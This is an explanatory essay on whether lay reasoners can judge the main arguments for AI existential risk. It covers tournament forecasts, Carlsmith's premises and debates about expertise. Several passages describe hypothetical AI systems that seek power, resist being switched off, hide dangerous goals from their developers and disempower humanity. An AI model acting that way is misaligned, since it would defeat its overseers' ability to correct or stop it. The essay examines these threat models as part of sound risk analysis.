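# Do the conceptual arguments for AI risk need specialist knowledge to judge?

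## The three arguments and the gap in risk estimates

Much of the case that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy or disempower humanity rests on three arguments: that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, that most goals give a system some reason to gain power, and that the people who train a system cannot directly see which goal it has learned. Philosophers have shaped the debate from its beginnings, and a patient reader can follow each argument without knowing how to program. But people disagree about whether judging the arguments takes specialist knowledge. The disagreement matters because two groups that have estimated the risk reached very different numbers.

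The Forecasting Research Institute measured the gap in 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, gave 0.38%, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. For a catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for catastrophe.

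### How the tournament produced these numbers

Superforecasters earned the name in earlier tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, a research programme of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over a year or two, they gave unusually accurate probabilities on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, but nobody can yet check their accuracy on questions about 2100.

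The XPT brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate and existential risk in general. It ran from June to October 2022 in four stages, which Ezra Karger, who helped to run it, described in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their forecasts. Next the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other and revise again. Finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in all.

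It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100 because few of them will be alive to receive the money. For short-run questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. For long-run questions, they asked participants for their own estimates without paying for accuracy, then paid them for good predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The headline figures are the unpaid estimates. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion moved neither side materially towards the other.

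Experts were not simply gloomier about everything, as the medians for 2100 show.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The AI and nuclear rows use experts on those subjects. On natural causes, where the geological record supplies a base rate, the groups agreed almost exactly. Karger takes this as evidence against explaining the gap by saying that experts are just worse at handling small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may still be about how fragile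 the world is.

Karger admits to having no good definition of "expert". The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who had experience thinking about one of the risks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of experts willing to spend four months on the project. The 3% estimate comes from only 29 AI experts, and the category doesn't distinguish people who train models from people who write about AI risk for think tanks.

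The two groups also came from different circles. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to two figures in the full report. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has made existential risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These figures make it hard to treat the experts' median of 3% as the view of AI researchers at large, though they don't prove that it is too high.

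The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked the general public about extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5% among people who gave percentages, but about 1 in 30 million among people who gave odds and saw examples of very rare events. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated this test with experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably vary less, since they are more used to such questions, but 0.38% is still not reliable to two digits. The ratio between the groups' estimates is somewhat more reliable, because both groups answered the same question in the same format.

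Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since collected forecasts from other people, but none gives a like-for-like update of the extinction figures. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of the world's population. The experts put this at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Those figures concern catastrophe and stop at 2050, so they cannot replace the 3% for extinction by 2100. A 2023 follow-up did ask about existential catastrophe, but it asked only 22 people, whom the institute brought together because they disagreed.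 Expectations of the technology have changed, however. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that within nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

### What the three arguments are

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first two arguments their best-known form in a 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A good accountant can keep the books for a hospital or a smuggling ring, and greater skill with ledgers would not determine which. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the thesis depends on what one means by intelligence. Bostrom meant skill at finding "instrumentally optimal plans and policies", or working out how to get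 what one wants. In that sense, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still not care about people at all. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible, which leaves open how likely one is.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. For example, more money would help both a person who wants to sail round the world and a person who wants to restore a church. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could also use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. Staying switched on would be useful to it too, because it couldn't prove theorems if someone switched it off.

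Bostrom's claim, as quoted in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has two parts. Bostrom first holds that reaching certain intermediate aims "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many situations. From this he infers that such aims are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad separates the two parts because the second does not follow from the first. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even though money would help with many goals, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the welfare of others. Anyone who argues from "power is useful" to "the system will seize power" therefore has to address what else the system cares about.

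The third argument, the opacity of learned goals, is that training shapes a system's behaviour without revealing the goal behind it, so a dangerous goal could go unnoticed. Similarly, if a new employee works late every evening of a six-month trial period, the manager can't tell from that alone whether the employee loves the work or wants a permanent contract and will coast once it is signed.

Developers are in a similar position because of how systems are trained. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, a system attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends on what the system did, so if two goals would have led to the same actions in every training situation, developers cannot use the scores to distinguish them. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests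 with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. This was a simple agent in a simple game, and Thorstad doubts that a system trained on most of human writing would go wrong so crudely. But the example does show that good behaviour in training can leave the goal undetermined. A further worry is that a more capable system with a dangerous goal would have a reason to hide it.

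### How they join into one case

None of the three arguments yields a probability of disaster on its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built them into a longer argument in 2021, with six premises about what will happen by 2070. Thorstad gives them, in slightly adapted form, roughly as follows:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic, meaning that they make plans and act on them in pursuit of goals.
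2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build aligned systems, which pursue the goals their designers intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures, which Thorstad labels "power-seeking": some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control.
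6. Catastrophe: this loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The three arguments mainly support premises 3 and 4. Orthogonality counters the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to share human values. Instrumental convergence supports premise 4 directly. It also supports premise 3, because it suggests that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Opacity explains how a misaligned system could look attractive to deploy. Judging the other premises takes different knowledge. The first is a forecast about technology, the second is mostly a matter of economics and politics, and the fifth depends on how well people and institutions would respond. The sixth is partly an ethical question, and Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject it.

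In Carlsmith's version each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of six conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises magnifies small disagreements about each one. Someone who gives every premise 56% ends up at about 3%, while someone who gives every premise 39.5% ends up at 0.38%. These results match the XPT medians, although the XPT asked a different question (extinction by 2100, with no list of premises). An eightfold gap can come from a moderate difference on every premise or a large difference on just one, and it does not require either side to find the other's view absurd. Carlsmith's own estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2070 was above 10%, as Bales and colleagues report.

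### What the experts' number could mean

Suppose that judging these premises takes specialist knowledge. Perhaps only someone who has trained large models has a feel for which goals training tends to produce, or only someone who knows alignment research can tell which proposed safeguards have already failed. Then the AI experts' 3% reflects information that a generalist lacks. A superforecaster who has read the same arguments and arrived at 0.38% should move some way towards the experts' figure because of their expertise, even without being able to say what was wrong with the lower one.

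If a careful outsider can judge the arguments about as well as an insider, the experts' 3% may show little more than that they found the arguments convincing. Many may have entered the field for that reason, in which case their agreement would be a result of who chose to join. Karger leaves open both that superforecasters know too little about the subject and that experts are biased towards seeing danger in it.

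So far, track records do not help decide between the two. Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical overall accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering within their own fields, although both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' estimates of the long-run risks. To judge whether the experts know something the superforecasters do not, we therefore have to examine the arguments and what a person would need to know to find a mistake in one of them.

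## The view that any careful reasoner can judge the arguments

One view is that finding a mistake in the arguments takes patience and clear thinking but hardly any knowledge of machine learning. On this view, the AI experts' 3% estimate deserves no extra weight just because it comes from them.

### A worry from 1879

Philosophers and essayists, chiefly Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, framed the modern arguments before deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) became the main way to build AI. The underlying worry is much older. Samuel Butler wrote in an 1863 letter that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" (TechSpot, *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*). In 1879, George Eliot devoted a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* to the idea, which Gross (2025) reprinted on the forum LessWrong in *AI Doomerism in 1879*.

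People were already arguing about who was qualified to worry about machines replacing humans when Eliot wrote. Her narrator's friend Trost expects machines to free people from drudgery. The narrator suspects that machines will eventually feed, repair and reproduce themselves, at which point natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". The machines would not be conscious and would bear humans no ill will. Trost blames the narrator's "incurable dilettanteism in science" and says that anyone who had understood a single delicate machine would know better. The narrator answers that a weaker grasp of the subject may make it easier to imagine being replaced.

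One commenter under Gross's post used the chapter to argue that if someone could state the core of the worry in the 19th century, it can't depend deeply on the details of modern machine learning. The commenter later made a narrower and better argument. Almost everyone can accept that advanced AI might be dangerous, but people dispute whether disaster is more likely than not. If 19th-century reasoning could have convinced someone that it is, then what convinces believers today is "probably something relatively abstract or philosophical", and they should stop presenting technical arguments as their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates.

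One reply is that an old argument can have new evidence for its premises. Another commenter gave the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, whereas the Wright brothers had technical reasons to think their aeroplane would fly. This commenter thought that abstract reasoning could justify raising an estimate of the risk above 5%, but not above 50%, and that facts about machine learning could then move it to either side of 50%. The first commenter accepted part of this, agreeing that someone who reached 5% by abstract reasoning, and 95% only after seeing deep learning, would have a concern rooted mainly in deep learning.

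Bayes's rule shows how much work the new evidence would have to do in that case:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

Moving from a 5% probability of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 19) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1) requires evidence 361 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Anyone who says deep learning has revealed evidence that strong is making a very strong claim, and nobody can check it by rereading Bostrom. But moving from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3% requires a ratio of only about eight, so fairly modest technical evidence could account for the whole gap, if the experts have it.

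A third commenter thought the new evidence might mostly concern timing. Suppose someone believes, on abstract grounds, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving this century, their estimate of catastrophe is 5%. If rapid progress raises that 10% to 80%, their estimate rises to 40%, even though their view of the three arguments hasn't changed. A generalist can follow this kind of evidence by watching test scores rise. The first commenter objected that AGI arriving sooner should cause more alarm only if it also arrives by a riskier method. That seems wrong for any question with a deadline, such as the tournament's question about 2100, because AGI that arrives after the deadline can't cause a catastrophe before it.

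Eliot also covers only part of the modern case. Her machines displace people by outcompeting them, and the chapter doesn't discuss training a system without being able to tell which goal it has learned. The age of the worry therefore has little bearing on the opacity argument, which is about how training works. It is more relevant to orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which a person can state without mentioning training.

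### Premises in plain words

People who hold this view can also say that the arguments are simple to follow. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called the core arguments "fairly intuitive". Their premises are that intelligence brings power, that companies are trying to build more intelligent systems, and that nobody understands those systems well or can reliably control their goals. Checking whether a conclusion follows from premises like these is a general skill, which lawyers and philosophers practise as much as programmers do.

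Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy, pointed out a mistake in one argument for AI risk that a reader can see without knowing anything about neural networks. In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), he discussed a common argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that most possible goals lead to terrible behaviour when a system pursues them effectively enough, so advanced AI will quite likely behave terribly. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With ten windows, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations do. Yet nobody expects to fly with a window open, because engineers don't choose combinations at random.

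Garfinkel lowered his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI accidents by roughly a factor of ten because of his doubts about the classic arguments. That drop is slightly larger than the gap between the AI experts' estimate and the superforecasters'.

Still, a careful reasoner can find a gap in an argument without knowing whether something can fill it. Judging whether training works like an engineer who closes the windows takes knowledge of training, and Garfinkel needed some of that knowledge for another of his objections. He imagined a house-cleaning robot whose only reward is for removing dust. It would throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions, and its developers would notice long before it became very capable. To build a robot that anyone wanted to use, they would have to improve its goals and its abilities together. If so, the picture of developers building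 a superintelligence first and then hurrying to give it good goals is misleading. Garfinkel conceded that this reasoning might fail for a task such as planning a city, where people could easily miss the harm in a bad plan. A careful outsider can follow the objection, but probably wouldn't have thought of it without knowing how people train robots.

The discussion between Eliot's two friends stalls at the same point, when the narrator insists that the prediction is "well argued from the premises" and Trost demands, "Whose premises?"

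An argument in plain words can also be hard to judge. Garfinkel's example is Zeno's paradox, an ancient Greek argument in three steps that motion is impossible. Everybody knows the conclusion is false, but by his account nobody could explain clearly what was wrong with the argument until about 1900, when mathematicians had the right concepts, including infinite sums. "Intelligence" and "goal" may be similarly hard to pin down, and we can't check the conclusion about AI by simple observation, as we can with motion. Garfinkel therefore gives some weight to vague common-sense doubts, even when the doubters argue badly. He adds that people who knew more about machine learning seemed more likely to feel that something was off, although some prominent researchers were very worried. If that impression is right, technical knowledge was helping people to sense a flaw before they could describe it.

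### Why so few outsiders checked

Garfinkel's main complaint was that the arguments had received too little scrutiny. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to change careers, but it drew few detailed critiques in good faith. Garfinkel named Robin Hanson, Katja Grace and Brian Tomasik as exceptions. Readers with doubts often assumed that they weren't expert enough to understand, or that somebody had already answered the point in a private document. Others took the arguments' wide acceptance as a sign that people had checked them. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, compared this to an information cascade, in which each person relies on the apparent agreement of the others and hardly anyone examines the evidence.

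This is probably the best point in favour of the view, because here respect for expertise did some damage by discouraging people from reporting gaps they could see. For example, a patient reader could have noticed that the book, as Garfinkel remembered it, contained no direct argument for expecting AI to leap suddenly in ability rather than improve gradually, although its main scenarios depended on such a leap.

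But the complaint doesn't show that generalists are the right people to do the checking. Garfinkel said we would worry if the case for climate change rested on "a couple of blog posts or conversations of generalists". Climate science has had decades of work by specialists, and he was asking for the AI case to become equally rigorous.

Critics have since become easier to find. In *More Was Possible*, Collier faulted Yudkowsky and Soares's book for premises that "aren't fully explained", a criticism a general reader could make. A reply to that review, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, welcomed the technical disputes that had broken out over "everything from scaling laws to neuron speeds". Scaling laws are measured relationships between the size of a model or its training and how well the model performs.

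Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made both kinds of criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the outcome. They complained that the book's main chapter on misalignment devotes about 800 words to a dialogue between aliens and over 1,400 to an imaginary AI company, with "effectively zero empirical research". Anyone can assess their other objection, which is to the suggestion that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of an AI's goals because many different goals could produce it. They argued that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

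Barnett and colleagues' answer to the book's comparison between training and evolution is harder to assess. Gradient descent, the training procedure, directly adjusts all of a network's parameters. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. They conclude that developers can predict what training will produce much better than anyone could have predicted the results of evolution. To judge whether this difference matters as much as they think, a reader has to know something about how networks learn.

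### How much weight each consideration gets

Joe Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument the three arguments support, has suggested that a good generalist might be better than a specialist at weighing considerations. Superforecasters who reviewed his report put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, compared with 5% in the report itself. Carlsmith commented that much of the disagreement is about "how much weight do you give to various considerations", and less about which considerations exist. He thought that weights are harder to argue about and may be where successful forecasters have the most advantage.

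For example, two people may agree that developers will see warning signs and that competition will tempt them to carry on anyway, but disagree about which will matter more. Experience of training models doesn't obviously help with that comparison, whereas superforecasters have a record of making similar comparisons well.

That record covers only short-run questions, though. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, because he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-run questions and was not much persuaded by their written reasons. Superforecasters also did not do clearly better than experts on the tournament questions that now have answers. How much weight to give some considerations also depends on technical facts. For example, warning signs matter less if a system can hide its goals.

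Carlsmith's suggestion also fits the view less well than it first appears. He wondered how much of what superforecasters know shows up in the reasons they write down. If much of it is missing, a careful reader can't check how they weigh the arguments any more than how an engineer does. We would then be deferring to superforecasters as specialists in judgment, which is very different from saying that any careful reasoner can judge the arguments.

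Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and treat much of the dispute about AI's future as philosophical. They consider whether AGI will transform society and leave aside whether it will do harm. They argue that people's answers depend on whether they think machines can be intelligent, how far ahead they are willing to predict, and whether they expect innovation to keep accelerating. In their view, science can't prove any of these positions. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". They want to broaden who counts as an expert. But they accept that many scientific questions, such as whether current methods can keep scaling up, are highly technical and that the public is justified in deferring to experts on them. AI experts' and superforecasters' expectations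 have risen recently, which is hard to explain if their views came mainly from temperament or a philosophy of history.

### Two approaches to AI risk

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has described two ways of thinking about the risk, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and ask which of their faults are serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, using thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that pursues paperclip production regardless of the consequences. Both camps expect misaligned objectives to become a bigger problem, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. The philosophers are more confident and think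 humanity's survival could be at stake.

If Philosophy is the right approach, careful outsiders lose little by not knowing today's systems. One commenter in the 1879 discussion said that studying current AI to learn whether a far more intelligent system would care about us is like studying beetle neurons to learn whether a modern government will. The dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* criticises reliance on past data through the spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, who tells people to ignore theory because every investor so far has received back 144% of their money. The listener is right to distrust this record, but people can recognise a Ponzi scheme because they know how such schemes work and have seen others collapse, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

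Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side and ended up dissatisfied with both Engineering and Philosophy. He thinks most machine learning researchers underrate Philosophy. Their systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, so future systems may fail in ways that no current system does, and engineers should therefore give thought experiments real weight. This is a good reason not to leave the question to people who build models. But his biggest disagreement with Philosophy is that he thinks well-chosen experiments on current systems can tell us a lot about future ones, and a person who can only follow the arguments can't tell which experiments are well chosen.

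## The view that judging them takes specialist knowledge

People who think judging the arguments takes specialist knowledge often point first to the wording. Phrases such as "a wide range of goals" and "by default" look like ordinary English but stand for technical claims, and a lay reader may assume the wrong claim without noticing. If specialists do judge the arguments better, the AI experts' 3% estimate deserves extra weight.

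In the statement that a wide range of goals would lead an AI system to seek power, "a wide range" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which goals count and how much weight each one gets, because there are infinitely many possible goals. Most readers will picture goals that a person might give a machine, such as curing a disease or running a factory. Even with the range and weights specified, as with Garfinkel's aeroplane windows, counting the possibilities doesn't show which ones developers will end up with.

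"By default" is ambiguous too. "AI systems will be misaligned by default" could mean that they will be misaligned if nobody tries to prevent it, or that they will be misaligned despite everything developers normally do. A bridge falls down by default in the first sense but not in the second. The second claim about AI is much more alarming, and judging it requires knowing what developers normally do.

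The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates statements that a novice can't understand, usually because of their vocabulary, from statements that a novice understands but can't check. The phrase "by default" can cause a worse problem than either, because readers may misunderstand the claim without realizing it, and so have no reason to look the phrase up as they would with unfamiliar jargon.

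The obvious reply is that writers should define their terms, since anyone can grasp the two meanings of "by default" once somebody points them out. If judging the arguments takes a specialist, specialists must know something that a definition can't convey.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think judging the arguments takes specialist knowledge. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without doing it. In AI, a person who trains models has contributory expertise, and a journalist who has spent years talking to such people might have interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that a person can acquire interactional expertise through conversation alone, and that it can be as good as a practitioner's understanding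 for making technical judgements. So a superforecaster wouldn't have to train a model to judge the arguments.

But interactional expertise takes a long time to gain. Collins spent nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves before he passed as one of them in an imitation game, a test in which judges try to tell a practitioner from a pretender by their answers. Even then, the organisers banned mathematical questions. Reading is a poor substitute for this immersion. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's earlier book, lists knowledge gained from a field's literature as a lesser form of expertise, since someone who has only read the papers may not know which ones specialists consider important.

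An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, shows what immersion can add. LIGO was designed to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to about the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. In a passage he wrote for his book on the project, Collins invited readers who had followed his account of the physics to work out how he had replied. If they couldn't, he wrote, they had less interactional expertise than he did, even if his clear explanations had made them feel otherwise.

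Collins had asked whether the prototype was using "power recycling", which the large instruments would need to have enough light. It wasn't, so the large instruments might have noise that nobody had seen in the prototype. Barish agreed that this could happen but considered it a matter of hard work, not a fundamental obstacle.

Readers of the AI arguments may be in the same position as Collins's readers. For example, they can easily follow the claim that a safety method should work on a large model because it worked on a small one, but will find it harder to know which difference between the two models to ask about.

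Collins had asked a good question, but LIGO still detected gravitational waves in 2015. A person can know the next move in an argument without knowing who is right. The imitation game has the same limitation, because a person could presumably learn to pass as an astrologer. Interactional expertise helps someone reach the truth only if the specialists they learn from are reliable.

The tournament's superforecasters had four months of discussion, partly with experts, which is more than reading but far less than a decade of immersion. Collins and Evans suggest that people who fall short of Collins's level ask which questions they couldn't answer and whether those gaps are serious enough to undermine their claims. This is a sensible standard for superforecasters too, since an estimate of extinction risk doesn't depend on every detail of how models work.

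### Choosing which expert to trust

A person who can't judge the arguments might still be able to judge the people making them. Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no confidence in their own opinions on the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each of them
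- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- whether either has an interest or bias that could distort their judgment
- how often each has been right before

Most of these ways of choosing between experts give little help with AI risk. A novice who couldn't follow the arguments could still reasonably infer that one expert knew more if that expert kept rebutting the other and the other never replied, but both sides of the AI debate have published long replies to each other. Counting the experts on each side helps only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Experts with similar credentials also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun considers the risk close to zero.

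Interests can distort research. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies have an interest in reassuring people about their products. But the funding and reputations of researchers who study catastrophic risk depend on people taking that risk seriously, so this evidence doesn't clearly favour either side.

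Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction, though. People can check shorter-term forecasts, but the tournament's resolved questions have not clearly favoured either group.

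The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a novice needs expertise to apply Goldman's tests well. A skilled debater can look better than a genuine expert. Scientists also have to rely on one another's work, and the healthy amount of reliance varies between fields, so an outsider can't easily tell sound agreement from groupthink. Levy concludes that people can use the tests to extend trust they already have, but not to establish trust when they don't know whom to believe. If he is right, telling superforecasters to defer to the experts isn't very useful, because someone who doubts AI-risk researchers has no neutral test of whether the doubt is justified.

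### Judging outside one's own field

A superforecaster could ignore all this and trust their own judgment of the arguments. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), would call that trespassing, meaning that a person who is competent in one field passes judgment in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne holds that experts need enough of a field's evidence and enough skill at interpreting it, and that people who learn they lack either have a reason to be less confident, unless they can offer a good defence.

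Ballantyne considers three defences of judging questions outside one's own field: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that one's own evidence already settles the matter, and that one's skills carry over. Superforecasters would mainly rely on the third. Ballantyne doubts this defence because experiments have often found that skills carry over badly. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure.

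Another of his examples is more encouraging. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to explain a battle of the American Revolution from incomplete and inconsistent documents. As a group, the historians did better than the students, even though some had not trained in American history, but the specialists in American history did best. Superforecasters may be like the historians who weren't specialists. Their habits of weighing evidence could make them better than most people at judging AI risk but still worse than a good specialist.

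But AI experts trespass as well. Ballantyne applies his argument particularly to "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is one of these. A researcher who trains models has no special knowledge of how governments will respond to an accident, and may never have practised turning uncertain evidence into probabilities. Ballantyne's argument therefore gives both the experts and the superforecasters a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't give the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate from 0.38% towards 3%.

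His remedy is never to trespass alone. If a colleague from the other field tests your answer and thinks it sounds right, you have more reason to believe it. The tournament's mixed teams came close to this, but each side told the other that its answer sounded wrong. Levy and Varley add in *Mind the guardrails* that a justified trespasser needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer, and by deferring they mean taking other people's opinions very seriously when deliberating. This is difficult when people disagree about whose field it is. The economist and blogger Noah Smith makes a similar complaint about Ballantyne in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to decide that an intellectual field belongs to one group of people.

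### Machine learning or alignment?

At least two groups could claim expertise on AI risk. Machine learning experts have a working knowledge of how AI systems are trained and how they behave. Alignment experts know the research on whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Many people have some of both kinds of expertise, but a person can have one without the other.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) argues that the relevant expertise is in alignment. He calls most AI researchers who doubt the risk "wrong experts", because building AI is a different skill from making it safe. He argues that someone may likewise know everything about cement without knowing where to put a building's emergency exits. He also compares lay critics to business executives giving opinions on cancer, when we would listen to a doctor trained to treat it.

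The comparison with cancer doctors assumes too much, because we can see whether a cancer specialist's patients recover, but nobody has a similar record of preventing AI catastrophes. Yampolskiy also defines risk sceptics as people who doubt the scientific consensus of the AI safety community. People who find the case for AI risk weak are less likely to join that community, so its consensus alone can't show that they are wrong.

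*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured how much the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

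Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (a more advanced statistical model) | 41% |

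Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the term seem even less known than it was. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it.

Even with that correction, many people who build AI systems have never studied one of the main arguments that such systems are dangerous. They may have come across the idea under another name, since most respondents didn't know the term but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

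The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with some machine learning concepts, especially Markov random fields. This doesn't show that they were missing anything important, because Field took the terms from university courses, and a person can know a lot about how language models acquire their behaviour without knowing much about Markov random fields.

### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

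Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. If so, learning the material would bring those sceptics closer to the worried experts, which supports the view that judging the arguments takes specialist knowledge.

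The correlation was only −0.23, though, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In the conclusion, Field describes the relationship between unfamiliarity and lower concern as strong, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

The cause could also run the other way. A machine learning researcher who finds the arguments convincing will probably read more about them and learn the vocabulary, while one who finds them silly will stop after the first article. The survey would show the same correlation even if reading changed nobody's mind.

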